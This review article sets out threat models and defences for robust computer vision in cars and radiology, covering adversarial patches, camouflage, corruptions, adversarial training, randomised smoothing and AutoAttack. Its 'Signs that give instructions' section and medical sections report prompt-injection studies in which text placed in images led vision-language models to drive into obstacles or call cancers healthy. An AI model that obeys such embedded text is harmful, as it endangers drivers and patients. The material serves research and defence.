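# Choosing threat models for robustness in safety-critical vision systems

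## What a threat model is and how robustness is measured

In computer vision, robustness is a model's ability to produce correct outputs when images differ from its training data. The difference may be deliberate, such as a sticker put on a road sign to fool a car. It may also come from fog, a dirty lens or a make of hospital scanner that was absent from the training data. A threat model states which changes a system should withstand, where they come from and how large they may be. Developers have to choose which changes to protect against, because protection takes computing time and data and often makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

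*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quantifies that choice in a small experiment on German traffic signs. A standard model, trained with no robustness intervention, classified 99.2% of ordinary sign images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 76.6% when a square patch, with colours computed to cause an error, covered 2.4% of each image. The protected version was trained further on masked signs, and it compares the model's answers on copies of the image with different regions masked out. It classified 85.7% of patched signs correctly but only 93.7% of ordinary ones, presumably because a mask big enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit.

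With this protection, a model would misclassify five or six more of every hundred ordinary signs and about nine fewer of every hundred patched ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what share of road signs carry such patches, which the experiment could not measure. The experiment also used only 2,000 test images, one training run per setting, and digital patches rather than physical ones.

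### What the model outputs and where it sits

The sign reader is a classifier that takes one image, already cropped to the sign, and returns a score for each of 43 sign types. A car also needs a detector, which takes the whole camera frame and returns boxes, each with an object type and a confidence score. Software drops the boxes below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates. A tracker links boxes from frame to frame, and the planning and control software uses the result to brake or steer.

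The choice of threshold affects robustness. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdROD* that a lower threshold can recover a stop sign whose score an attacker's patch has pushed down, but it also lets in more false detections. They also tested a detector given adversarial training, which is training on images altered to raise the model's error as much as possible. The success rate of one patch attack against stop signs fell from 73% to 19%. On unattacked images, recall, the share of real objects the detector finds, fell from 51.5% to 50.3%. The recall figures cover every object type in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they do not show how many unattacked stop signs the retrained detector would miss.

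In radiology, a scanner sends its images to the hospital's archive, where a model may process them before a radiologist opens them. The output might be a probability that a lung has collapsed, or an outline around a suspected tumour. Some hospitals use the probability to move urgent cases up the reading list, while others display the outline beside the image. The radiologist signs the report and another doctor acts on it. A model's error can do harm even if a radiologist reads every scan, because a wrongly low probability can leave an urgent case waiting.

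Component-level results describe the vision model alone, while system-level results describe what the whole vehicle or clinical process does. Zhao (2025) insists on this distinction in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* because safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, which no score for the model alone captures. Nearly all the measures below are component-level.

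### Three threat models as formulas

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution that supplied the training data. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ grows as the output gets worse. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the expected loss is the error rate. Standard training tries to minimize the average loss on images from $D$.

For a deliberate attacker, the quantity of interest is the expected loss under the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta$:

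$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation $\delta$ for each image, tailored to the model being attacked. Adversarial training searches for model parameters that make this average small.

A corruption is a degradation that nobody chose in order to cause an error, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Here the maximum gives way to a second average, over a distribution $C$ of corruptions:

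$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(c(x)),y)\big]$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness this way, using accuracy in place of loss. The definition requires $C$ to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. This is hard to achieve, and the paper's own benchmark weights its 15 corruption types equally in the final score. A fleet in a snowy country would need different weights from one in a desert.

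The remaining case is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The formula is the shortest of the three and the hardest to evaluate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$D'$ is the new distribution, which might cover another city, night instead of day, or patients from another hospital. It need not be a modified version of $D$, and there is no natural limit on how much it can differ from $D$. Developers usually learn about $D'$ by collecting images from it, which they may not be able to do before the system is in use.

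It is useful to distinguish attacks from distribution shifts because, as the formulas show, an attack depends on the model under attack, whereas fog or a new scanner is the same whichever model is installed. Not every paper makes this distinction; *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats attacks as a kind of distribution shift.

### Budgets, norms and what the attacker knows

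An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, and no model could then give the right answer. So a threat model for attacks needs a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually measure the change with a norm, which combines all the pixel changes into one number.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels, each with brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker raises every pixel by 4, and another raises only one pixel, by 8.

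- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel: 4 for the first attacker, 8 for the second.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares: $\sqrt{4\times 4^2}=8$ for the first and $\sqrt{8^2}=8$ for the second.
- The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of pixels changed: 4 for the first and 1 for the second.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows only the first attack, a budget of one changed pixel allows only the second, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 8 allows both. Much of the research on attacks uses $\ell_\infty$ budgets of a few brightness levels, which allow a faint change to every pixel. The sticker on a sign is closer to an $\ell_0$ budget, which allows any change to a small number of pixels, with the added condition that those pixels form one square.

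Norms are convenient, but they are a poor measure of whether a change alters what an image shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of rose hips. Heavy noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation each change it by 240/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and it still shows rose hips. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A budget large enough to include ordinary blur would therefore also require the model to give the old label to a picture of a different object. Very small budgets avoid this problem, but they exclude most effects of bad weather and poor optics, which is one reason corruptions need their own threat model.

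The budget covers only what an attacker can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that a threat model also state the attacker's goals and knowledge, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) organises its taxonomy of attacks along similar lines. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as having a stop sign read as a speed limit. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attack works without it, perhaps by sending images to the system and observing its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against a white-box attacker who also knows the defence. A model that survives that test should also survive less informed attackers, but surviving less informed attackers doesn't show that it would pass the white-box test. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers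 for each image, but should not count on keeping the method secret.

In the sign experiment, Saxena and colleagues computed their patches against the classifier without its masking step, so the 85.7% is the accuracy against an attacker who ignores the defence. A better-informed attacker might do more damage. They also report a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker within the budget. If the model gives the right answer on an unpatched image under all 666 single masks and mask pairs, then no patch of the permitted size can change the protected system's answer. The protected model met this condition on 60.0% of test images. Its accuracy on the test images against the worst patch therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, which is a wide range for anyone deciding whether to install it.

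### Why the measures disagree

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images from the same source as the training data. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the model gets right under every change the attacker's budget allows. The accuracy loss from an intervention is the drop in clean accuracy it causes, in percentage points. The sign reader lost 5.5 points, 1.3 from the extra training and 4.2 from the masking.

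A model's robust accuracy can be much lower than its average accuracy under random perturbations. Suppose an image has 20 possible perturbations, all equally likely, and one of them causes an error. The model fails the worst-case test on that image, but it is right 95% of the time when a perturbation is chosen at random. If every test image were like this, robust accuracy would be 0% and average accuracy would be 95%.

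Probabilistic robustness lies between the two. For a single image it is the probability that the output stays correct when $\delta$ is drawn from a stated distribution $r$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

In the example, this probability is 0.95. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds a tolerance $\rho$ and counts an image as a success if the probability is at least $1-\rho$. The example just passes with a tolerance of 5% but fails with 1%. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the test approaches the worst case.

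The conclusions one draws from their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, depend heavily on which column one reads. Perturbations could change each pixel by up to 8/255. All figures are percentages of test images, except that the second column averages over 100 random perturbations of each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Random perturbations | Under attack | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations |
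|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Adversarial training | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The standard model has the best clean accuracy but performs very poorly under attack. Adversarial training is the only one of the three methods that resists the attack, but it lowers accuracy by 10 points. The third method, which trains on the average loss over the worst share of randomly drawn perturbations, keeps almost all of the clean accuracy and handles random perturbations best, but it is as vulnerable to the attack as the standard model. A theoretical result from Robey and colleagues suggests a similar pattern. They proved that, for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes, the clean accuracy lost by making a model robust to most perturbations shrinks to zero as the number of input dimensions grows, for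 any tolerance above zero, while the accuracy lost by making it robust to all perturbations does not.

Researchers disagree about the last column. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods and concluded that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", beating most methods designed for the purpose. They count only images that the model classified correctly before perturbation, and they think Robey and colleagues were probably mistaken to include the others. On CIFAR-10 at 1% tolerance, they report scores of 98.0% for adversarial training, 94.9% for training with random uniform noise and 89.8% for standard training. But the adversarial training score covers fewer images, because that model has lower clean accuracy. Multiplying each score by the model's clean accuracy gives roughly 82%, 89% and 85%, which moves adversarial training from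 first to last of the three.

The restricted count is reasonable for measuring how stable a model's correct answers are. For a deployment decision, the unrestricted count seems better, because a driver or a patient is exposed to all the errors, including those on clean images. Zhao compares the perturbed output with the model's own original output instead of the true label, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores well. The distribution $r$ in these experiments is random pixel noise within a small budget, which is very different from snow or a badly positioned patient.

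When no attacker is expected, Zhao favours the probabilistic measure, arguing that safety cases need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level and seldom need it to be zero. Carlini and colleagues see a use for worst-case tests even then, because random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. A thousand vehicles running at 30 frames a second each would process a billion frames in a little over nine hours. But a worst-case test that finds a failure does not show how often it will occur, and a safety engineer needs that frequency to weigh the failure against a loss of accuracy across all ordinary images.

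### The families of intervention

Developers have a fairly short list of ways to make a vision system more robust:

- Adversarial training uses worst-case images within a budget as training data.
- Augmentation adds noise, blur, random crops or synthetic weather to the training images.
- Risk-based training penalises errors over a distribution of perturbations; a recent relative, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trains on attacks but gives the most extreme ones less weight.
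- Preprocessing compresses, filters or coarsens each image before the model receives it.
- Repeated prediction combines the model's answers on several noisy or masked copies of an image, sometimes with a mathematical guarantee.
- Ensembles combine the outputs of several different models.
- Broader data collection adds images from new places, times of day and equipment.
- Safeguards outside the model include backup sensors, fail-safe behaviour and human review.

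They reduce accuracy by very different amounts, even within a family. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied nine common defences to traffic-sign classifiers. On one small network, storing brightness in fewer levels lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points, while randomly resizing and padding the image lowered it by 22 points. On a larger network of a different design, the same resizing and padding lowered it by 3 points.

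## The case for defending against a deliberate attacker

A developer who can implement only a few of these interventions might plan for a deliberate attacker first, even if attacks are rare. A low average error rate on a test set of sampled images is weak evidence of how a system will perform on images an attacker has chosen.

Machine-learning tests usually assume that training and test images come independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that an attacker breaks both parts of this assumption. The test images no longer come from the same distribution because the attacker searches for unusual ones, and they aren't independent because the attacker can reuse any that cause errors. Suppose a sign reader fails on one in a million of the ways a stop sign can look. That would be an excellent record on ordinary roads, but an attacker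 who finds a version that fails offline and prints it can cause an error every time a car passes the junction of their choice.

Thousands of cars may run the same software, so a sign that fools one will probably fool the others. Attacks also carry over between different models. Goodfellow describes an experiment in which researchers built images to fool four networks and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%, depending on which network was left out, though the changes to the images were large, at roughly 17 brightness levels per pixel. In a car, errors may also spread beyond the vision model, because its output goes to planning and control software with little or no human oversight (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025, *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*).

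However, reusing an attack can weaken it. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on four driving planners in simulation. On a single driving recording, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four. When one patch had to work across all the recordings, the planner DiffusionDrive came unsafely close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%, while GTRS-Dense was little affected.

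The attacker-first view also has a mathematical argument in its favour. Let $r$ be any distribution over the perturbations in the allowed set $\Delta$. Then for every image

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y)$$

because an average cannot exceed a maximum. A model with a low worst-case loss therefore also has a low loss under sensor noise or light compression, provided these stay inside $\Delta$, and nobody has to estimate how often they occur. This is attractive given how hard it is to find realistic frequencies for corruptions.

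The proviso excludes heavy blur and most bad weather, which fall outside the usual budgets. The inequality also applies only within a single model. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard model handled random perturbations better than the adversarially trained one, even though it failed almost every time under attack. So a worst-case guarantee limits the damage from small accidental perturbations, but it doesn't show that the guaranteed model handles them best.

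### From faint noise to camouflaged cars

Two groups discovered these attacks at about the same time. Battista Biggio and colleagues published first, in 2013. Late that year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for people to notice could make an image classifier fail consistently, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Both groups used the model's gradient, which shows which way to change each input value to increase the error.

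It was unclear at first whether such attacks would survive printing, distance and changes of angle, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts several years of claims and rebuttals. In the best-known result, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labeled it as a different sign of their choosing in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The classifier was a research model with 91% accuracy, according to the poster *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, and it only had to name signs, not find them in a street scene. Responding to an early version of the work, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop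 signs* that detectors still recognized the altered signs. Eykholt's group then designed new posters and stickers against a detector, which missed the stop sign in most of the frames they filmed.

Many driving systems now merge several camera views into a single overhead map of their surroundings and locate vehicles on it in three dimensions. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi in printed camouflage and photographed it with a six-camera rig, collecting 150 samples from various distances and angles. They counted an attack as successful if a model that detected the car in its normal paint failed to detect it in camouflage. The success rate was between 42% and 64% on four detectors, and averaged 51% on the three not used to design the pattern. An older camouflage, made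 for single-camera detectors, had success rates of 29% to 43%. A predicted box that overlapped the car's true position too little also counted as a miss, so in some samples the model may have detected the car in the wrong place rather than failed to detect it at all.

Adding a different type of sensor may not solve the problem. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) inserted a simulated pedestrian-like figure 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car in 50 moments from real driving recordings. In 64% of trials, both a camera-only detector and one that combined cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, missed the figure. Both missed an ordinary simulated pedestrian in only 1%. The attack used only the detectors' final boxes and confidence scores, and when Li and colleagues replaced one detector or the other, both detectors still missed the figure in 54% or 66% of trials. However,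 nobody has built the figure, and its LiDAR reflections were also simulated. The combined detector also missed the ordinary simulated pedestrian in 20% of trials, which suggests that it had trouble detecting these artificial figures even without an attack.

These are all component-level results, and missing an object in one frame does not necessarily make a moving car crash. A saboteur could also remove the stop sign instead of trying to fool the vision system.

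### Signs that give instructions

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Some experimental driving systems use them to choose the car's next action. A model that can read a road sign can also read a sign put up by an attacker, and may treat it as an instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views. They designed the signs on one set of images and tried them on another. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's action in 82% of cases, compared with 2% when there was no sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, it did so in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without, so many of those errors would have happened without an attack.

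The researchers then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked. GPT-4o output the command to proceed in 88% of trials when the sign was on the obstacle and 92% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% when there was no sign. One answer included a description of the collision risk, followed by the sign as a reason to go ahead. The attacker in these tests knew the model's standing instructions, which a real attacker might not know. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

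An attacker may not even need to know what the user asked the model. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on 10 models without using the user's question. Printed text misled the models in 70% to 98% of simulated trials and in over 80% of trials on a ground vehicle, though the tasks were navigation and planning rather than road driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

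Pixel budgets are of little use here because the attack is a legible, plainly visible sign. The developer also cannot tell the model to ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected driving model that was told to drive ahead but turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The same model also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. The defence has to distinguish signs that have authority over traffic from signs that don't, which requires understanding the scene.

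### Who would attack a medical image?

In medicine, the person who submits an image may have the clearest motive to alter it. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) starts from a familiar kind of billing fraud, in which providers choose diagnostic codes that bring higher payments. Suppose an insurer will pay for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies the photograph as malignant. A clinic paid per operation could add a faint perturbation to photographs of harmless moles and collect the fee each time. The clinic has lawful access to the images, and a doctor glancing at an altered photograph would notice nothing wrong. This argument rests on incentives rather than recorded cases of altered images, but the incentives exist wherever payment depends on an automated reading.

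Other studies altered the medical content itself. Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used a generative model to add and remove lung tumours in CT scans, and deceived both radiologists and a detection model. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, did something similar with mammograms. Their diagnostic model misclassified 69% of the altered images whose originals it had classified correctly, and five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

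A more robust model probably wouldn't help with this kind of tampering. If someone draws a convincing tumour into a scan, a model that detects a tumour has classified the image correctly. Digital signatures seem a more suitable defence because they show whether a file has changed since it left the scanner.

Vision-language models are vulnerable to a much cruder attack. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and added instructions, either in the image or in the accompanying text, to report that the organ looked healthy. The share of lesions that GPT-4o missed rose from 22% to 89%, and three other models also got much worse. For GPT-4o, tiny or low-contrast writing worked about as well as large, clear text. An instruction to behave ethically lowered the attack's success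 rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not help the other models. With only 18 images, these rates are imprecise, but the effect is too large to be chance.

The same weakness appears in video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) found that false text displayed throughout surgical clips cut accuracy from 80% to 50% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. They name criminals seeking a ransom and states trying to disrupt hospitals as possible attackers. These attackers would first need access to the images on their way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues think this is plausible because hospitals often receive scans from outside, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send them on to an external company's model.

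### Adversarial training, step by step

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem in which the developer chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the worst-case loss defined earlier:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

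The loss here has to be smooth and grow as the model gives less probability to the correct label, because a loss that is only ever 0 or 1 has no useful gradient.

Nobody can try every perturbation of an image, so researchers approximate the inner maximum. The fast gradient sign method does it in one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

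$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, training on one batch of images goes as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. This is the projection $\Pi_\Delta$.
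4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps ten times.
5. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images.

Ten attack steps require about eleven gradient computations per update instead of one, but they make the attack stronger. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict a car's path from a numerical description of nearby traffic. A single step increased the error in the predicted final position by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, and ten steps increased it by up to nearly 8 metres.

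Training of this kind can work against attacks the developer already has. Lyu and colleagues retrained their detectors on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car. The camouflage had cut the main detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, from 0.618 to 0.191. Retraining raised it to 0.615. A smaller detector, which had started at 0.721, recovered only to 0.479. But both detectors were tested on the same pattern they had trained on. According to Goodfellow, defenders usually win when the attacker moves first, and the unsolved problem is an attacker who studies the finished defence and then designs a new attack.

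TRADES, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separates two aims that the formula above combines:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities change under the worst perturbation, and is zero if they don't change. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that change counts relative to the ordinary loss.

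Suppose a model with two possible answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and the worst perturbation lowers this to 0.6. The ordinary loss is about 0.11 and the divergence about 0.23. With $\beta=1$ the two terms have comparable influence, but with $\beta=6$ the divergence term rises to 1.36 and dominates training. In the original experiments, $\beta=6$ gave higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy than $\beta=1$. The divergence term doesn't use the correct label, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving the same wrong answer before and after the perturbation.

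### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a better attack won't succeed. Certified defences do provide one, for a stated set of perturbations. The most widely used for large models is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

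$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula works because a small shift in the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and there is a limit to how many of them can then cross into another class.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with $\sigma=0.5$, an answer with a probability of 99% has a guaranteed radius of 1.16, and one with 60% has a radius of 0.13. The system has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the system can certify a radius of at most about $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies, even if they all agree, and about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which is far too many for a car that must process 30 frames a second.

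The changes these guarantees cover are also small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. If an attacker spreads a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical input, each value changes by about a third of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows each value to change twelve times as much. A visible sticker is far outside the radius, so a sign reader would need a guarantee made for patches, such as the one from the masking method that certified 60% of signs in Saxena and colleagues' experiment.

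### Why early defences failed, and what AutoAttack changed

Many defences without proofs looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Most had masked the model's gradients, for example by rounding pixel values or adding a random step, which left PGD with no useful gradient to follow. The model still made errors, but the attack could no longer find them. Goodfellow notes that images made to fool a different, undefended model often still fool the defended one, which is a sign of gradient masking.

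In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke or weakened 13 newer defences, many of whose inventors had already tried to attack their own methods. Accuracy measured under one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because another attack might find more errors, and inventors have little incentive to look for one that does.

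AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), removed most of the choices that a defense's inventors had in how to test it. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and an attack that uses random search and needs no gradient. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

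Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the evaluation themselves, flag results that may be unreliable and invite others to submit stronger attacks. They also exclude defences that tend to mask gradients, including all randomised ones, so randomised smoothing cannot appear there. A standard test still matters for models trained with sound methods. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for ImageNet models from the leaderboard under both AutoAttack and a 100-step PGD attack. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack, enough to reverse the order of some. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

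The leaderboard covers what is easy to standardise. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and Goodfellow describes the exercise as a tool for basic research rather than a model of real security problems. Someone building a sign reader or a tumour detector will find no ranking for stickers, camouflage or hidden text, and has to design an attack on their own system to test it.

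## The case for putting noise, weather and image defects first

Rain, glare, dirt and darkness will degrade the images from a car's camera, even though it may never be attacked. Hospital images also vary in quality, because low-dose scans are noisy and patients move. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) therefore argues that robustness to corruptions is often more relevant in practice than robustness to attacks. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) also favours putting corruptions first. It reports that accuracy often falls by as much as 30–40% on naturally degraded images, and that researchers have given this problem much less attention than attacks.

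Ordinary testing can hide these failures because each bad condition is uncommon. If 2% of a fleet's images are foggy and the model gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most 2 points. Fixing the problem would also only slightly lower the average loss that training minimises. Drenkow and colleagues treat corruptions as rare cases of the conditions a system was built for, and separate them from distribution shifts, which are true changes in those conditions. By their definition, snow in Florida is a corruption, while a move to a country with different road signs is a distribution shift.

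Fog also doesn't adapt to defences, so a realistic fog test will be as informative next year as it is today. An attacker, by contrast, can study a new defence and look for a way round it. Developers can list the main corruptions in advance and imitate most of them in software. Attacks do more damage per image, though. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an attack cut the standard model's accuracy from 94% to 1%. The case for putting corruptions first therefore depends on how much more often they occur, and on how easily developers can reduce the damage they do.

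### ImageNet-C and its score

Most research on corruptions uses ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by degrading the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet in software. Its 15 corruption types fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, shot noise and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
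- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 degraded copies of the whole test set. The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The score compares it with the error rate of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

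Suppose a model misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images at the five fog levels, and AlexNet misclassifies 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The model's fog score is 250/400, or 62.5%. If its JPEG errors add up to 175 against AlexNet's 250, its JPEG score is 70%, and the mean over these two types is 66.25%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives extra weight to corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Cutting the model's error by 10 points at every severity would lower its fog score by 12.5 points but its JPEG score by 20. Someone choosing a model for a car should therefore look at the plain error rates for the conditions the car will meet.

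ResNet-50, a 2015 network that researchers still use as a common baseline, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its accuracy falls from 76.1% on clean images to an average of 39.2% on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, and its better mCE came from its higher accuracy on clean images. Some larger networks improved on both scores, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

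### How much bad weather degrades driving systems

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded in clear conditions. A standard detector's average precision fell from 36.4 to 12.2 out of 100. The same type of detector kept half its score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which probably explains the larger loss.

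They also used a more realistic fog, in which contrast fades exponentially with distance. At its three densities, an object loses 95% of its contrast at about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Average precision fell to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 respectively.

Real weather did less harm than the simulated corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. It scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on images labelled rainy and 23.6 on snowy ones. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. But many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. The simulated corruptions probably exaggerate ordinary bad weather, and the real images probably leave out most of the severe kind.

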